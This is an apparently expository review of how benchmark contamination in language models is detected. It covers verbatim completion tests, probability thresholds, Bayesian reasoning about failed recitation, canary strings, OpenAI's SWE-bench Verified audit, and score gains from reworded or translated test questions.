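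With greedy decoding, the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 37 of 5,000 training passages (0.74%). A completion test would therefore have missed more than 99% of passages that were certainly in the training data. When the model had to supply only ten tokens, it succeeded on 7.54% of passages, but the false-positive rate was 1.84%, about a quarter as high.

Completion tests on benchmarks involve the same trade-off. If a tester withholds the last fifth of a 60-token question, the model has to produce only 12 tokens, which it can sometimes guess. A longer continuation makes a match more informative, but the model will then fail to reproduce almost every text it saw in training.

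Measuring the probability that a model assigns to a passage's ending avoids this drawback. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a ten-token ending needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorised, because many unseen endings were highly predictable. For 50-token endings, the threshold was about 0.000009, because hardly any unseen ending had a higher probability. A tester would need over 300,000 samples to have a 95% chance of generating an ending just above that threshold at least once. As the ending grew from one token to 50, the share of training passages above the threshold for that length rose from about 0.5% to 2.7%.

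Twelve of the 5,000 controls contained text from before 2024. Such controls can score highly because the model has memorised them, which raises the threshold and makes the test miss other memorised passages. Removing the twelve raised the estimated share of memorised passages from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest false-positive rate. The table compares the greedy result with another run that used the cleaned controls and the model's full probabilities instead of only the 40 most probable tokens. All figures are for 50-token suffixes.

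| What counts as memorised | Training passages | Unseen passages |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with greedy decoding | 0.7% | 0.02% |
| Probability above the threshold for 0.1% false positives | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Probability above the threshold for 1% false positives | 12.4% | 1% |
| Probability above the threshold for 10% false positives | 33.2% | 10% |

In the last row, a single passage above the threshold is weak evidence, because one in ten unseen passages also passes. But the gap of 23 percentage points between the groups is about 30 times the share that greedy decoding reproduced. Cooper and colleagues treat such gaps as a lower bound on how much the model has memorised, provided the controls are well matched. The controls here may not be, because entries from 2024 may describe events absent from the model's training data, which would make them harder to predict even if the model had not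 memorised the older entries' wording. The greedy result shows how rarely the model reproduces a training text, and it doesn't depend on the controls.

### Memorised passages that nobody could sample

Cooper and colleagues also examined whole books, using Llama 3.1 70B. They chose four books from Books3, which was in the model's training data, and paired each with a book that the same author published after the model's training cutoff. For example, they paired *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a 2025 novel from the same series. Moving through each book in small steps, they calculated the model's probability of producing the next 50 tokens given the previous 50.

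A single book is not a random sample of passages, so this comparison has no false-positive rate. The threshold is the highest score that any stretch of the newer book reached, rounded up to the next power of ten. Cooper and colleagues first removed passages that the newer book quotes from older sources. *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model could well have memorised.

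The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. They are this small because each is a product of 50 token probabilities. A score of 10⁻²⁷ corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.29 per token, and 10⁻²¹ to about 0.38. No 50-token stretch of the author's new prose scored above the threshold, whereas many stretches of the older book did.

| Book in the training data | Threshold | Share of the text above it |
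|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none |

These results don't depend on passages that barely clear the threshold. When Cooper and colleagues required a score 100,000 times higher, the shares for the first three books were still 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4%. The comparison assumes that one newer book is a fair guide to how predictable the older one would have been. Reviews, summaries and quotations of a famous novel are also all over the web, so the model may have learned some of the wording from them.

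Sampling cannot practically recover most of this memory. If a passage has a probability of 10⁻²¹, a tester would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of producing it. At a thousand attempts per second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues treat 100,000 attempts per passage as a realistic limit. Within that limit, a tester could extract passages covering 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code*, although the model had memorised 68.5% of the book.

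Beam search takes far less computation than repeated sampling and reaches some passages that sampling is likely to miss. It keeps several of the most probable partial continuations at each step, so it can get past a position where the correct token is only the second most probable. With about as much computation as 20 samples per passage, it recovered exact copies covering 10.4% of the book, slightly less than 100,000 samples would. But these copies included passages, making up 1.8% of the book, that a tester could not count on seeing in 100,000 samples.

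The books show why Cooper and colleagues do not treat a failed extraction as evidence that a text was absent from the training data. *Killer Instinct* was in the data, yet the model treated almost all of it like new prose, and testers could extract only a small part of what the model had memorised of *The Da Vinci Code*. Even the comparison of probabilities can only support a claim of memorisation or leave the question open, because it limits false positives but does not measure how many memorised texts it misses.

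### Benchmark questions after fine-tuning

Benchmark questions are shorter than Wikipedia passages and novels, and they come with answers. *No Memorization, No Detection* (Sela, 2026) tested whether different detectors could recognise benchmark items that a model had been fine-tuned on. The items came from HumanEval, GSM8K (school maths word problems) and MATH (competition maths problems). The models were Pythia versions with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters.

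For each mathematics benchmark, Sela fine-tuned the models on 300 ordinary items plus 1, 5 or 10 copies of 100 further items, including their solutions. Sela then tested whether the detectors could distinguish those 100 copied items from another 100 left out of training, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. HumanEval is smaller, with 32 items in each of these two groups.

One detector, CDD, uses only a model's outputs. It gives the model a question, takes one greedy answer and 50 sampled answers, and measures how many samples nearly match the greedy one. The idea is that a memorised solution comes out almost the same every time. CDD does not compare the output with the benchmark's text, but it depends on the model repeating itself almost word for word.

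Two other detectors use probabilities. Perplexity is a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(loss on the text ÷ number of tokens)

Training on a text lowers the model's perplexity on that text, which is 2 if every token has a probability of 0.5. Min-k% Prob averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable tokens in a text, in this case the bottom 20%. A text that the model was trained on should contain fewer tokens with very low probabilities.

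Sela varied how much of the model the fine-tuning could change. The lightest setting used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains added weights equal in number to about 0.2% of the model's parameters. Full fine-tuning changed every weight. The table gives the detectors' accuracy for the 410-million-parameter model after three passes over the data.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | Copies | CDD | Perplexity | Min-k% Prob |
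|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | light | 10 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| HumanEval | light | 10 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| MATH | light | 10 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| GSM8K | full | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GSM8K | full | 10 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MATH | full | 10 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

After light fine-tuning on ten copies, the output-based detector, CDD, did no better than guessing, while perplexity identified most GSM8K items correctly. With full fine-tuning, a single copy of each GSM8K item was enough for perplexity to separate seen from unseen items without error, but CDD was still at chance. On MATH, CDD remained at chance even after ten copies.

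Sela repeated the light GSM8K condition on eight more random splits of the data. Across all nine, accuracy averaged 0.50 for CDD and 0.76 for perplexity. Changing CDD's settings did not help in this condition either. Sela chose each detector's cut-off using the same items that measured its accuracy, which slightly inflates all the accuracy figures. The results were similar on a measure that needs no cut-off. In random pairs of one copied and one unseen item, perplexity was lower for the copied item 86% of the time, while CDD did no better than chance.

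Sela describes the light condition as learning without memorisation, because the model does not repeat the training text. But if any rise in a text's probability counts as memorisation, the model has memorised many of these questions even though it does not output them.

However, the gap between the detectors doesn't prove that the model had stored a hidden copy of the solution. Sela measured perplexity on the wording of the question, whereas CDD used the model's answers, and a model might become familiar with a question without storing its solution. In one GSM8K problem, Martha loses half of her 18 crayons and buys 20 more. The lightly tuned model gave a total of 42 in its greedy answer and 38 in a sampled one, although the correct answer, 29, had appeared in its training data ten times. After full fine-tuning, both answers repeated the benchmark's solution word for word.

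The models were also very small. Earlier work had found that CDD performed well on models with 7 billion parameters, and Sela suggests that even light fine-tuning of a model that size trains enough weights for it to start repeating itself. All the contamination came from fine-tuning just before the test, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model retains of a question that appeared once in pretraining. Sela didn't study benchmark scores either. The accuracy figures measure how well each detector sorted the questions, not whether the models answered more of the copied questions correctly.

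## What a successful and a failed reproduction each prove

In completion tests, models rarely reproduce text they saw in training, and even more rarely reproduce text they didn't see. A success is therefore much stronger evidence that a model saw the text than a failure is that it didn't.

### Bayes' rule for one question

Bayes' rule gives the size of the difference. It works with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% means odds of 1, and a probability of 80% means odds of 4. For the claim that a model saw a text in training, the rule is:

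odds after the test = odds before the test × (probability of the result if the model saw the text ÷ probability of the result if it did not)

The Wikipedia test that Cooper and colleagues ran on OLMo 2 32B supplies both probabilities. The model completed the last ten tokens of 7.54% of the passages from its training data, against a rate of 1.84% for unseen passages. The odds therefore change by these factors:

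success: 7.54 ÷ 1.84 ≈ 4.1

failure: 92.46 ÷ 98.16 ≈ 0.94

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model saw a passage. A successful reproduction raises that probability to about 80%, while a failed one lowers it only to about 49%. The table also gives results for 50-token endings and for a hypothetical test that catches 95% of exposed texts, with every row starting from 50%.

| Test | Seen texts reproduced | Unseen texts reproduced | Probability of exposure after a success | Probability of exposure after a failure |
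|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 10-token endings | 7.54% | 1.84% | 80.4% | 48.5% |
| OLMo 2, 50-token endings | 0.74% | 0.04% | 94.9% | 49.8% |
| Invented test | 95% | 1.84% | 98.1% | 4.8% |

The 0.04% for unseen 50-token endings comes from a single match among 5,000 passages, and Cooper and colleagues found that this passage contained text from before 2024. The true rate may therefore be lower, which would make a successful reproduction stronger evidence than the table suggests.

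A success is strong evidence that the model was trained on a text whenever the test reproduces seen texts many times as often as unseen ones, even if it rarely reproduces either. A failure is strong evidence that the model wasn't trained on the text only if the test reproduces nearly everything the model has seen. With the same 1.84% false-positive rate, a test would have to reproduce about 89% of seen texts for one failure to lower the probability of training from 50% to 10%.

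Even odds are only a convenient starting point. If a benchmark has been on the public web for years, a tester might put the probability of exposure at 90% before running any test. A failed ten-token completion lowers that to 89.4%. For a benchmark that its designers have kept private, the tester might start at 10%. A successful ten-token completion raises that to only 31%, and a successful 50-token completion raises it to 67%.

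The rates depend on the kind of exposure. Wikipedia passages differ from benchmark questions, and a model that trained on many late copies of a question may recite it far more than 7.54% of the time. Suppose a tester considers three possibilities equally likely: the model never saw the question, saw a few early copies, or saw many late copies. Suppose the chances of a successful completion are 2%, 3% and 90% respectively. After a failed completion, the probabilities of the three possibilities are 48%, 47% and 5%. The tester can nearly rule out heavy, late exposure but still can't tell light exposure from none.

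### A hundred failures are not a hundred pieces of evidence

A benchmark has many questions, so a tester might hope to combine many weak results into strong evidence. Suppose the benchmark was either entirely in the training data or entirely absent, and a model fails to complete any of 100 questions. Each failure multiplies the odds of exposure by about 0.94. If the tester multiplies by that factor 100 times, the odds fall to about 0.0025, which takes the probability of exposure from 50% to 0.25%.

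That calculation assumes that, if the model was exposed, its failures on different questions are independent. But a single cause can produce all the failures. If the benchmark appeared only early in a long training run, later training may have overwritten the traces of every question. If each question appeared once among trillions of tokens, that was too little exposure for the model to memorise any of them. The 7.54% rate is also one model's average across passages, and it may differ for other models and benchmarks.

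Suppose that in half of all cases of exposure, the traces are so faint that the model completes exposed questions no more often than new ones. In those cases, 100 failures are exactly as likely as they would be without exposure. The remaining cases contribute almost nothing, because 100 failures would be very unlikely in them. The combined factor is:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.50

If a model is equally likely to have been exposed to a benchmark or not, a failed reproduction lowers the probability of exposure to about one third. Another thousand failures would not lower it further, because a model that was trained on the benchmark but did not retain it would fail in the same way as one that was never trained on it.

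A refusal to recite has a similar effect. If a chat model declines all such requests, it fails on seen and unseen questions alike, so the failures don't change the odds that it was trained on the benchmark. A tester can check for this by asking the model to continue a famous text that it has almost certainly memorised. For the other common causes of failure, a different kind of test helps more than asking additional questions.

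Successes also need care when a tester tries many questions. Cooper and colleagues stress that their false-positive rate applies to each passage separately, and doesn't limit the chance of a false finding somewhere in a large set. If an unexposed model completes 1.84% of ten-token endings, and the outcomes are independent, it has an 84% chance of completing at least one in 100. A tester who reports that one success and leaves out the 99 failures hasn't shown that the model was exposed. The useful comparison is between the number of successes and the number on a matched set of new questions. At the OLMo 2 rates, the tester would expect about 7.5 successes in 100 for seen text and 1.8 for unseen text.

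### Reciting text that was not in the training data

Successful reproduction does not always show exposure either. The simplest exceptions are short matches, which can easily be coincidence. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) criticises a study for accepting five-word matches as signs of memorisation. The study did not run the usual checks to estimate how often such matches occur by chance.

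A tester can also help the model too much. One extraction method searches for a prompt that makes a model output a chosen text, and the search counts as successful if the prompt is shorter than the text. Cooper and colleagues used it to make Llama 2 13B output a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." The method also worked for a sentence of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson spoke during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model's training ended. The method's success is therefore not evidence that Llama 2 memorised Gretzky's line, though it may well have.

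Even with an ordinary prompt, a model can sometimes reproduce text that researchers have deleted from its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document, gave the model the first 25 and checked whether greedy decoding produced the other 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 of these passages.

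Liu and colleagues then deleted the completed passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch. When they removed only exact copies, the new model still completed about 40% of the passages. In a stricter version, they also removed any 50-token stretch of training text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the passages. The new model still completed about 1% of the passages, or roughly 1,500. These percentages were similar for models of different sizes.

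A model trained without exact copies of the passage still reproduced the opening of the American Declaration of Independence with "(and women)" added after "all men". Deleting exact copies of this altered version does not remove the original, and a model can learn nearly all the same words from that. Liu and colleagues checked a random selection of the passages that were still reproduced, and found close variants of every one in the training data.

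As deletion became stricter, the surviving passages were less often famous quotations and more often patterns that a model can continue without having seen the particular text, such as Roman numerals in order, a list of months or a scale of bulk discounts. To check this, Liu and colleagues gave the surviving passages to GPT-2 XL, an older model of similar size trained on different data. The stricter the deletion, the larger the share of survivors that GPT-2 XL could also complete, as one would expect if they were predictable patterns. The researchers found no case in which a model had composed a distinctive passage without a close variant or an obvious pattern to work from.

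The 40% is not a false-positive rate for completion tests, because Liu and colleagues began with passages that a model had already completed. That selection favours predictable texts and texts with many variants. The rate to use in Bayes' rule is the share of all comparable unseen passages that a model completes, which is far lower. Many of the passages in the 40% also count as exposed if exposure includes near copies. The clearest cases of reproduction without exposure are the predictable patterns that remained after the stricter deletion.

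In their reply, Cooper and colleagues count near copies as training text, so by their definition a model that completes the altered Declaration shows memory of the original. They note that Liu and colleagues did not remove near copies from the passages they treated as unseen. Cooper and colleagues had found the same problem in their own controls in earlier work on near-verbatim copies. They judged that some of the held-out Wikipedia passages that OLMo 2 could reproduce were genuine cases of extraction.

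A matched comparison also controls for predictable patterns. If a benchmark's questions all follow a template, new questions in the same template will be just as easy to complete. The model will then succeed no more often on the benchmark than on the new questions, so the tester will not claim memorisation.

This reply works when the controls are as predictable as the questions under test. It is weaker for a single unusual question. If a benchmark question ends with a list of months, the false-positive rate among ordinary questions understates how easily a model could complete it without having seen it. The tester would need other questions that end in lists. Cooper and colleagues accept that good controls do not always exist. For example, there will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to use as controls, so a tester would have to use other detective fiction and explain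 the looser match.

### Canary strings

Canary strings largely avoid the problem of predictability, because a model can't work out a random code. The best-known one comes from BIG-bench, a collection of language model tasks published in 2022. Its code has 32 hexadecimal digits and more than 10³⁶ possible values. If a model outputs the code without web search, and the prompt didn't contain it, a lucky guess is extremely unlikely.

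The LessWrong post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that several leading models have reproduced the BIG-bench code, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model's training data almost certainly included text that contained the code.

That text may not have included any benchmark questions. Discussions of BIG-bench were also meant to carry the code, and it appears in blog posts about evaluating AI. Other benchmarks include it in their own, longer codes so that a filter for BIG-bench would also remove their files. A model could therefore have learned the code from an article about contamination or from the files of a different benchmark. Even if the model did see BIG-bench questions, knowing the code doesn't show that its score rose.

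Failure to recite the code is weak evidence as well. People often copy questions without the code, and a developer might delete the code from a document and leave the questions. A long random code is also hard to recite exactly unless the model saw it many times.

For GPT-4, there is better evidence than the code. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) discloses that portions of BIG-bench entered the training data by mistake, and that OpenAI therefore left the benchmark out of its results. The blog post *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) relays a test of the base model on 19 of the benchmark's tasks. The model recalled large portions of the code for some of them, including one on simple arithmetic. OpenAI's disclosure doesn't name the portions that were in the data, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-4 was trained on the tasks it did not recall.

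What the result means for Gemini 3 Pro depends on how Google filters its data. The LessWrong post reports that Dave Orr, a product manager for AI at Google, confirmed that the company doesn't remove documents for containing a canary string. Google uses other methods to exclude benchmarks, which the post describes as weaker because they can miss benchmarks that Google did not think to exclude. They might also miss a blog post that shows a model's reasoning on benchmark problems, or a discussion among ornithologists about the answer to a hummingbird question.

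Orr replied that Google's filtering is stronger than filtering by canary string. It searches for the benchmark questions themselves, so it should catch both the blog post and the hummingbird discussion, whether or not they contain the canary string. The author asked whether Orr really thought that models would know no details of distinctive questions that people had discussed online. Orr answered that the filter was probably imperfect but pretty good, and spoke only for Gemini. Orr would have used both methods.

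If Google's filter works as Orr describes, it would remove documents with benchmark questions but keep an article that contained only the code, so Gemini 3 Pro would probably still know the code. Its successful recitation is therefore poor evidence that it saw the questions. Recitation would be more informative if the developer removed every document with a canary string, because it would show that the filter had let something through. The author finds the result for Claude Opus 4.5 harder to explain because Anthropic's public statements often suggest that the company filters by canary string.

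Searching for questions requires a list of benchmarks. Filtering by a canary string can also exclude lesser-known benchmarks that reuse the string, but it misses copies that lack it. Both methods may miss a question that someone has reworded and posted without the string, and Orr did not explain how Google's filter handles rewording.

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports a leak of this kind, in which reworded questions from GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, entered the model's training data. GPQA consists entirely of test questions, but the website that hosts the dataset labels them "train" by default. The developers tracked the model's benchmark scores during the last phase of pretraining, but the slow rise on GPQA looked to them like a real improvement. Other people found the problem by inspecting the training data. A completion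 test on GPQA's original wording might well have missed it too, since the model had trained on different wording. The developers now check their data for word sequences shared with benchmarks, but this would not reliably catch another set of reworded questions.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks it had helped select in 2024. Each task gives a model a software project and a description of a problem, and hidden tests check the model's changes. The tasks come from real problems that programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source projects, so the correct solutions were public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description,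 for some tasks.

OpenAI's search was much more thorough than an ordinary completion test. For each task, it used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the task description, the original fix and the tests. It could try different prompts over up to 15 turns, and could write the opening words of the other model's reply. A judge model rated how much the replies revealed about the task. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples it published.

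Some reproductions include details that a model would be unlikely to guess. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a programmer had changed in the astronomy library Astropy, and quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash was given only a task's ID and produced the corrected rule for valid usernames in the web framework Django, with the right line numbers.

Whether a reproduction counts as successful can depend on how it is scored, as GPT-5.2's example shows. The task was to stop Django querying its database when a login attempt has no username. GPT-5 supplied part of the description as a hint, and GPT-5.2 produced the two lines of code that the programmer had added, including a check for a missing password that the hint did not mention. OpenAI describes this as the exact fix. But GPT-5.2 put the lines before the existing code that looks elsewhere for the username,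 and the original fix puts them after it, so a test that compared the full text of the two changes would have recorded a failure.

OpenAI doesn't report running the same procedure on fixes that programmers wrote after the models' training ended. That comparison would show how often a model can produce a convincing match through guesswork or accidental hints when another model that has the answer prompts it for 15 turns. The comparison matters more when the match is a short, natural fix than when it is a comment quoted exactly.

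The results also don't show that the models trained on the benchmark's own files. A model could have learned a fix, and the number that identifies it, from the project's public records. Angulo and colleagues classify a leak of source material alone as "derivative" rather than direct. But this benchmark copied its descriptions and fixes from those records, so the records contain essentially the same content as the test items. Filtering by canary string would not remove them, because they don't contain the benchmark's string.

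OpenAI goes further and concludes that models which have seen the problems are more likely to solve them. Part of its evidence is a review of 138 tasks that its earlier model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The review found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details and rejected other working solutions. A model that has memorised those details can pass such tests when an equally capable model that hasn't seen them can't.

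GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this setting around version 4.1 or 4.2. Django's release notes include that fact, so the model could have used it without having memorised the original fix. Exposure could plausibly raise a score this way, but OpenAI did not compare GPT-5.2 with a version that had never seen the material, so the size of any advantage is unknown.

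OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model produced a complete fix word for word. The lower rate is better evidence of less contamination than the absence of a complete fix, since a model can memorise useful details without reproducing every line. But the comparison is fair only if the fixes in both benchmarks are equally easy to reproduce. If those in SWE-bench Pro are longer, models would reproduce fewer of them in full even after the same exposure.

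## Higher scores without verbatim recall

Researchers who train open models on benchmark questions can compare an exposed model with an unexposed one, which OpenAI could not do in its audit. In several of these experiments, the exposed model scored higher even though it had seen the questions only in reworded or translated form, or long before the test. If such a model also fails to recite the questions, it has gained an advantage without reproducing them, but most of the researchers did not test recitation.

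### What can help besides the wording

Answering a question correctly requires less memorisation than reciting it. Suppose a model gives the correct option of a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.30 and a wrong option 0.32. If exposure raises the correct option's probability to 0.33, the model's answer changes from wrong to right. If exposure also raises the probability of each of the question's 50 tokens from 0.30 to 0.33, the chance of sampling the whole question is still only about 10⁻²⁴.

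A model can remember an answer without the wording around it. One MMLU question asks which meat goes into a Reuben sandwich. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found a reworded version, without the four options, in a public collection of training examples. A model that learned to connect "Reuben" with "corned beef" could answer the MMLU question without being able to reproduce its wrong options (turkey, bologna and pepperoni).

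The same can happen when the model has to write text. In the gap-filling test of *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, a model that remembers what happens in a passage could fill the gap correctly in its own words. The paper would not count this as near-verbatim reproduction, because its threshold for that is a ROUGE similarity of 0.8 to the missing text. It acknowledges that membership inference (guessing from a model's probabilities whether a text was in its training data) would be a more rigorous check.

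A model can also learn how to solve an item. Yang and colleagues quote a GSM8K test question in which Emil is 19 and, at 24, will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. The task is to find the sum of the father's and brother's current ages. Another GSM8K problem has the same structure, but with Diane, who is 16 and will turn 30. The solution to both is to double and halve the future age, subtract the years until then from each result, and add the two. A model that learned these steps from Diane's problem could use them to get the answer to Emil's, which is 50. If Emil's own problem had leaked into the training data, the model might likewise retain the steps but not the names and numbers.

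Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the answer format. A model that has seen a benchmark's prompts may have learned to reply with a single letter, or to put the final number where the marking program looks for it. It then loses fewer points for answers the program can't read.

Lastly, exposure might leave a trace too weak to change any answer until later training on similar questions strengthens it. Before then, neither a completion test nor a benchmark score would reveal the trace.

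Held-out questions from the same benchmark help separate these explanations, because a remembered answer helps only with its own question, a method also helps with other questions of the same structure, and familiarity with the format helps with every question in that format. How much each contributes probably depends on what leaked. According to *Excess Separability*, verbatim copies, paraphrases, source documents and discussions of a benchmark all inflate scores, but by different mechanisms and to different degrees.

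### Training on reworded tests

Yang and colleagues had a language model reword the questions of three benchmarks without changing their meaning. In one GSM8K question, ducks that "lay" 16 eggs per day became ducks that "produce" 16 eggs each day. They then trained models on the reworded versions and tested them on the originals. Llama 2 13B rose from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K, and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU after 16 passes over the reworded questions and options. A related coding model, CodeLlama 13B, rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval after training on reworded Python solutions. Training on solutions translated from Python into C raised its score only to 48.2%.

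These are very large advantages, but the training was far more intense than it would be in an accidental leak. The experiment also had no held-out questions, so the scores do not show which mechanism produced them. Yang and colleagues state that a model trained on altered test questions will not complete the original ones, but they measured only the advantage and did not test this claim.

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much of a text's wording a model learns from altered copies, which Yang and colleagues did not do. They generated artificial 100-token passages and chose by coin flip which to add to a model's training data, together with altered copies. They then checked how well membership inference could separate the added passages from the rest, and calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect.

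In four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, training on a copy of a 100-token passage with 10 tokens replaced added at least 60% as much memorisation of the original as training on an exact copy did. With half the tokens replaced, a copy added 13 to 19% as much. Shilov and colleagues call this mosaic memory, because the model pieces a text together from overlapping fragments. Near copies also made the passages easier to extract, so a model could become able to reproduce a question partly because it was trained on many slightly different versions.

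Paraphrases contributed less. Shilov and colleagues tested them on only one model, where a paraphrase added between 13% and 34% as much memory as an exact copy, depending on which language model wrote it. The paraphrases that shared the most word sequences with the original added the most. Copies with 15 tokens replaced at random, which garbles the meaning, added more memory than any of the paraphrases. Shilov and colleagues conclude that this kind of memory depends mostly on shared wording and only slightly on shared meaning.

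Together, the two studies suggest that paraphrases can greatly raise a score while teaching a model little of the original wording. The evidence is indirect, because Shilov and colleagues measured memorisation and extraction but not benchmark scores, and their passages had no answers to learn. If repeated passes add up as separate copies do, 16 passes over a paraphrase would also add as much memorisation as two to five exact copies. Some of the models Yang and colleagues trained might therefore have been able to recite parts of the original questions.

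Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, included held-out questions, which the earlier work lacked. They split each benchmark in half and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on one half, using either exact copies or rewritten versions that required the same solution. They then tested the model on the original questions from both halves. The table shows the results for MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form, and MBPP, a set of short Python tasks.

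| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | Half used in training | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| MuSR | rewritten stories | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| MBPP | exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| MBPP | rewritten tasks | 55.1% | 53.6% |

Before fine-tuning, the model scored 66.0% on MuSR and 46.4% on MBPP. After fine-tuning, it improved by about 20 points on MuSR stories it had not seen in any form, so remembered answers cannot explain the gain. Fine-tuning on texts that resembled MuSR but did not duplicate its problems barely changed the score. The training examples included worked solutions by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, which may have taught the model how to approach such stories.

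On MBPP, training on exact copies added 17 points on the tasks in the training half but only 2 on the others, as one would expect if the model mainly remembered particular solutions. Training on rewritten tasks helped about equally with both halves. But on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rewritten puzzles hardly raised the score, and the most heavily altered ones lowered it by about 9 points.

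Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a lower rate of such duplicates, based on the rate in Olmo 3's own training data. They mixed four rewritten versions of each of 125 MuSR questions into 10,000 fine-tuning examples. After ten passes, three models outscored versions fine-tuned on clean data by 13 to 17 points on those questions and by 10 to 11 points on the other 125. Part of the Olmo model's gap on the other questions arose because the clean version got worse.

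This study, too, measured advantage without testing recitation. But its results on unseen questions count against the premise that exposure raises scores only through memory of the test, because the model could not have remembered those questions.

### Training on translated tests

In translation experiments, researchers have measured both scores and recall in the same models. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, translated MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and MathQA (maths word problems) into seven languages. They continued pretraining Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5 7B on one translated benchmark at a time, deliberately overfitting the models to it. They then tested the resulting 42 models on the original English benchmarks.

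They also tested recall in two ways. In the first, a model received a question and had to continue with the text of its answer options. In the second, it saw the question with one option hidden and had to supply that option, and GPT-4o judged whether the model's answer matched the hidden option in meaning. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on MMLU.

| Extra training | Score on English MMLU | Options continued correctly | Hidden option recovered |
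|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 10.0% | 8.2% |
| English test | 98.0% | 73.3% | 4.8% |
| Spanish translation | 80.6% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| French translation | 79.2% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Korean translation | 68.1% | 4.8% | 1.2% |

The model trained on the Spanish translation gained 16.8 points but reproduced less of the English test than the original model. It recovered the hidden option for 1.4% of questions. If the questions in the recall test were typical, these could account for at most 1.4 points of the gain, even if exposure had turned every one from wrong to right. At least 15 points would then have come from questions on which recall failed.

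Most of the 42 models showed the same pattern as Llama 3 8B. On the English test, 35 scored higher than the original model, and all seven exceptions were on ARC-Challenge, where Yao and colleagues suspect poor translations. All but one of the 42 continued the English options less accurately than the original model.

The row for the English test shows how much the evidence of recall depends on the procedure. The model in that row had trained on the exact wording, and its score had risen by 34 points. It could continue the options 73% of the time, but it did worse on the hidden-option test than the model with no extra training. A tester who used only the hidden-option test would have found no sign of recall.

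These results are the clearest evidence that a model can gain an advantage from a benchmark without reproducing it, but they have limits. Both tests measured recall only in English, and a model trained heavily on a Spanish test could probably recite it in Spanish. Training on another language may also have made the models worse at continuing English text in general, which would explain why they recalled less than the original model. The original model also had no extra training, so some of the gain may come from practice with the format.

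A further test suggests that memorised answers played a part. Yao and colleagues replaced the wrong options of each question with correct answers to other questions. This should make the questions easier, because many of the new options are irrelevant. The contaminated models' scores hardly improved, possibly because the models had memorised all the options as correct answers.

Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, repeated the experiment with Arabic and varied the share of test questions used in training. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on English training questions plus none, 10%, 50% or all of the translated test questions. All four models scored higher on the English MMLU with each increase. Mistral 7B rose from 57.7% with none of the test questions to 69.0% with all of them, and Llama 3.2 1B rose from 33.2% to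 43.1%. When the models had to fill in a hidden answer option, the average overlap between their text and the original was at most 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it did not rise consistently with the share of test questions.

Llama was a partial exception. After Abbas and colleagues shuffled the options, Llama at the 50% dose still reproduced the position from the original order in 64% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. It had apparently retained something about the test's layout, although it could not reproduce the wording.

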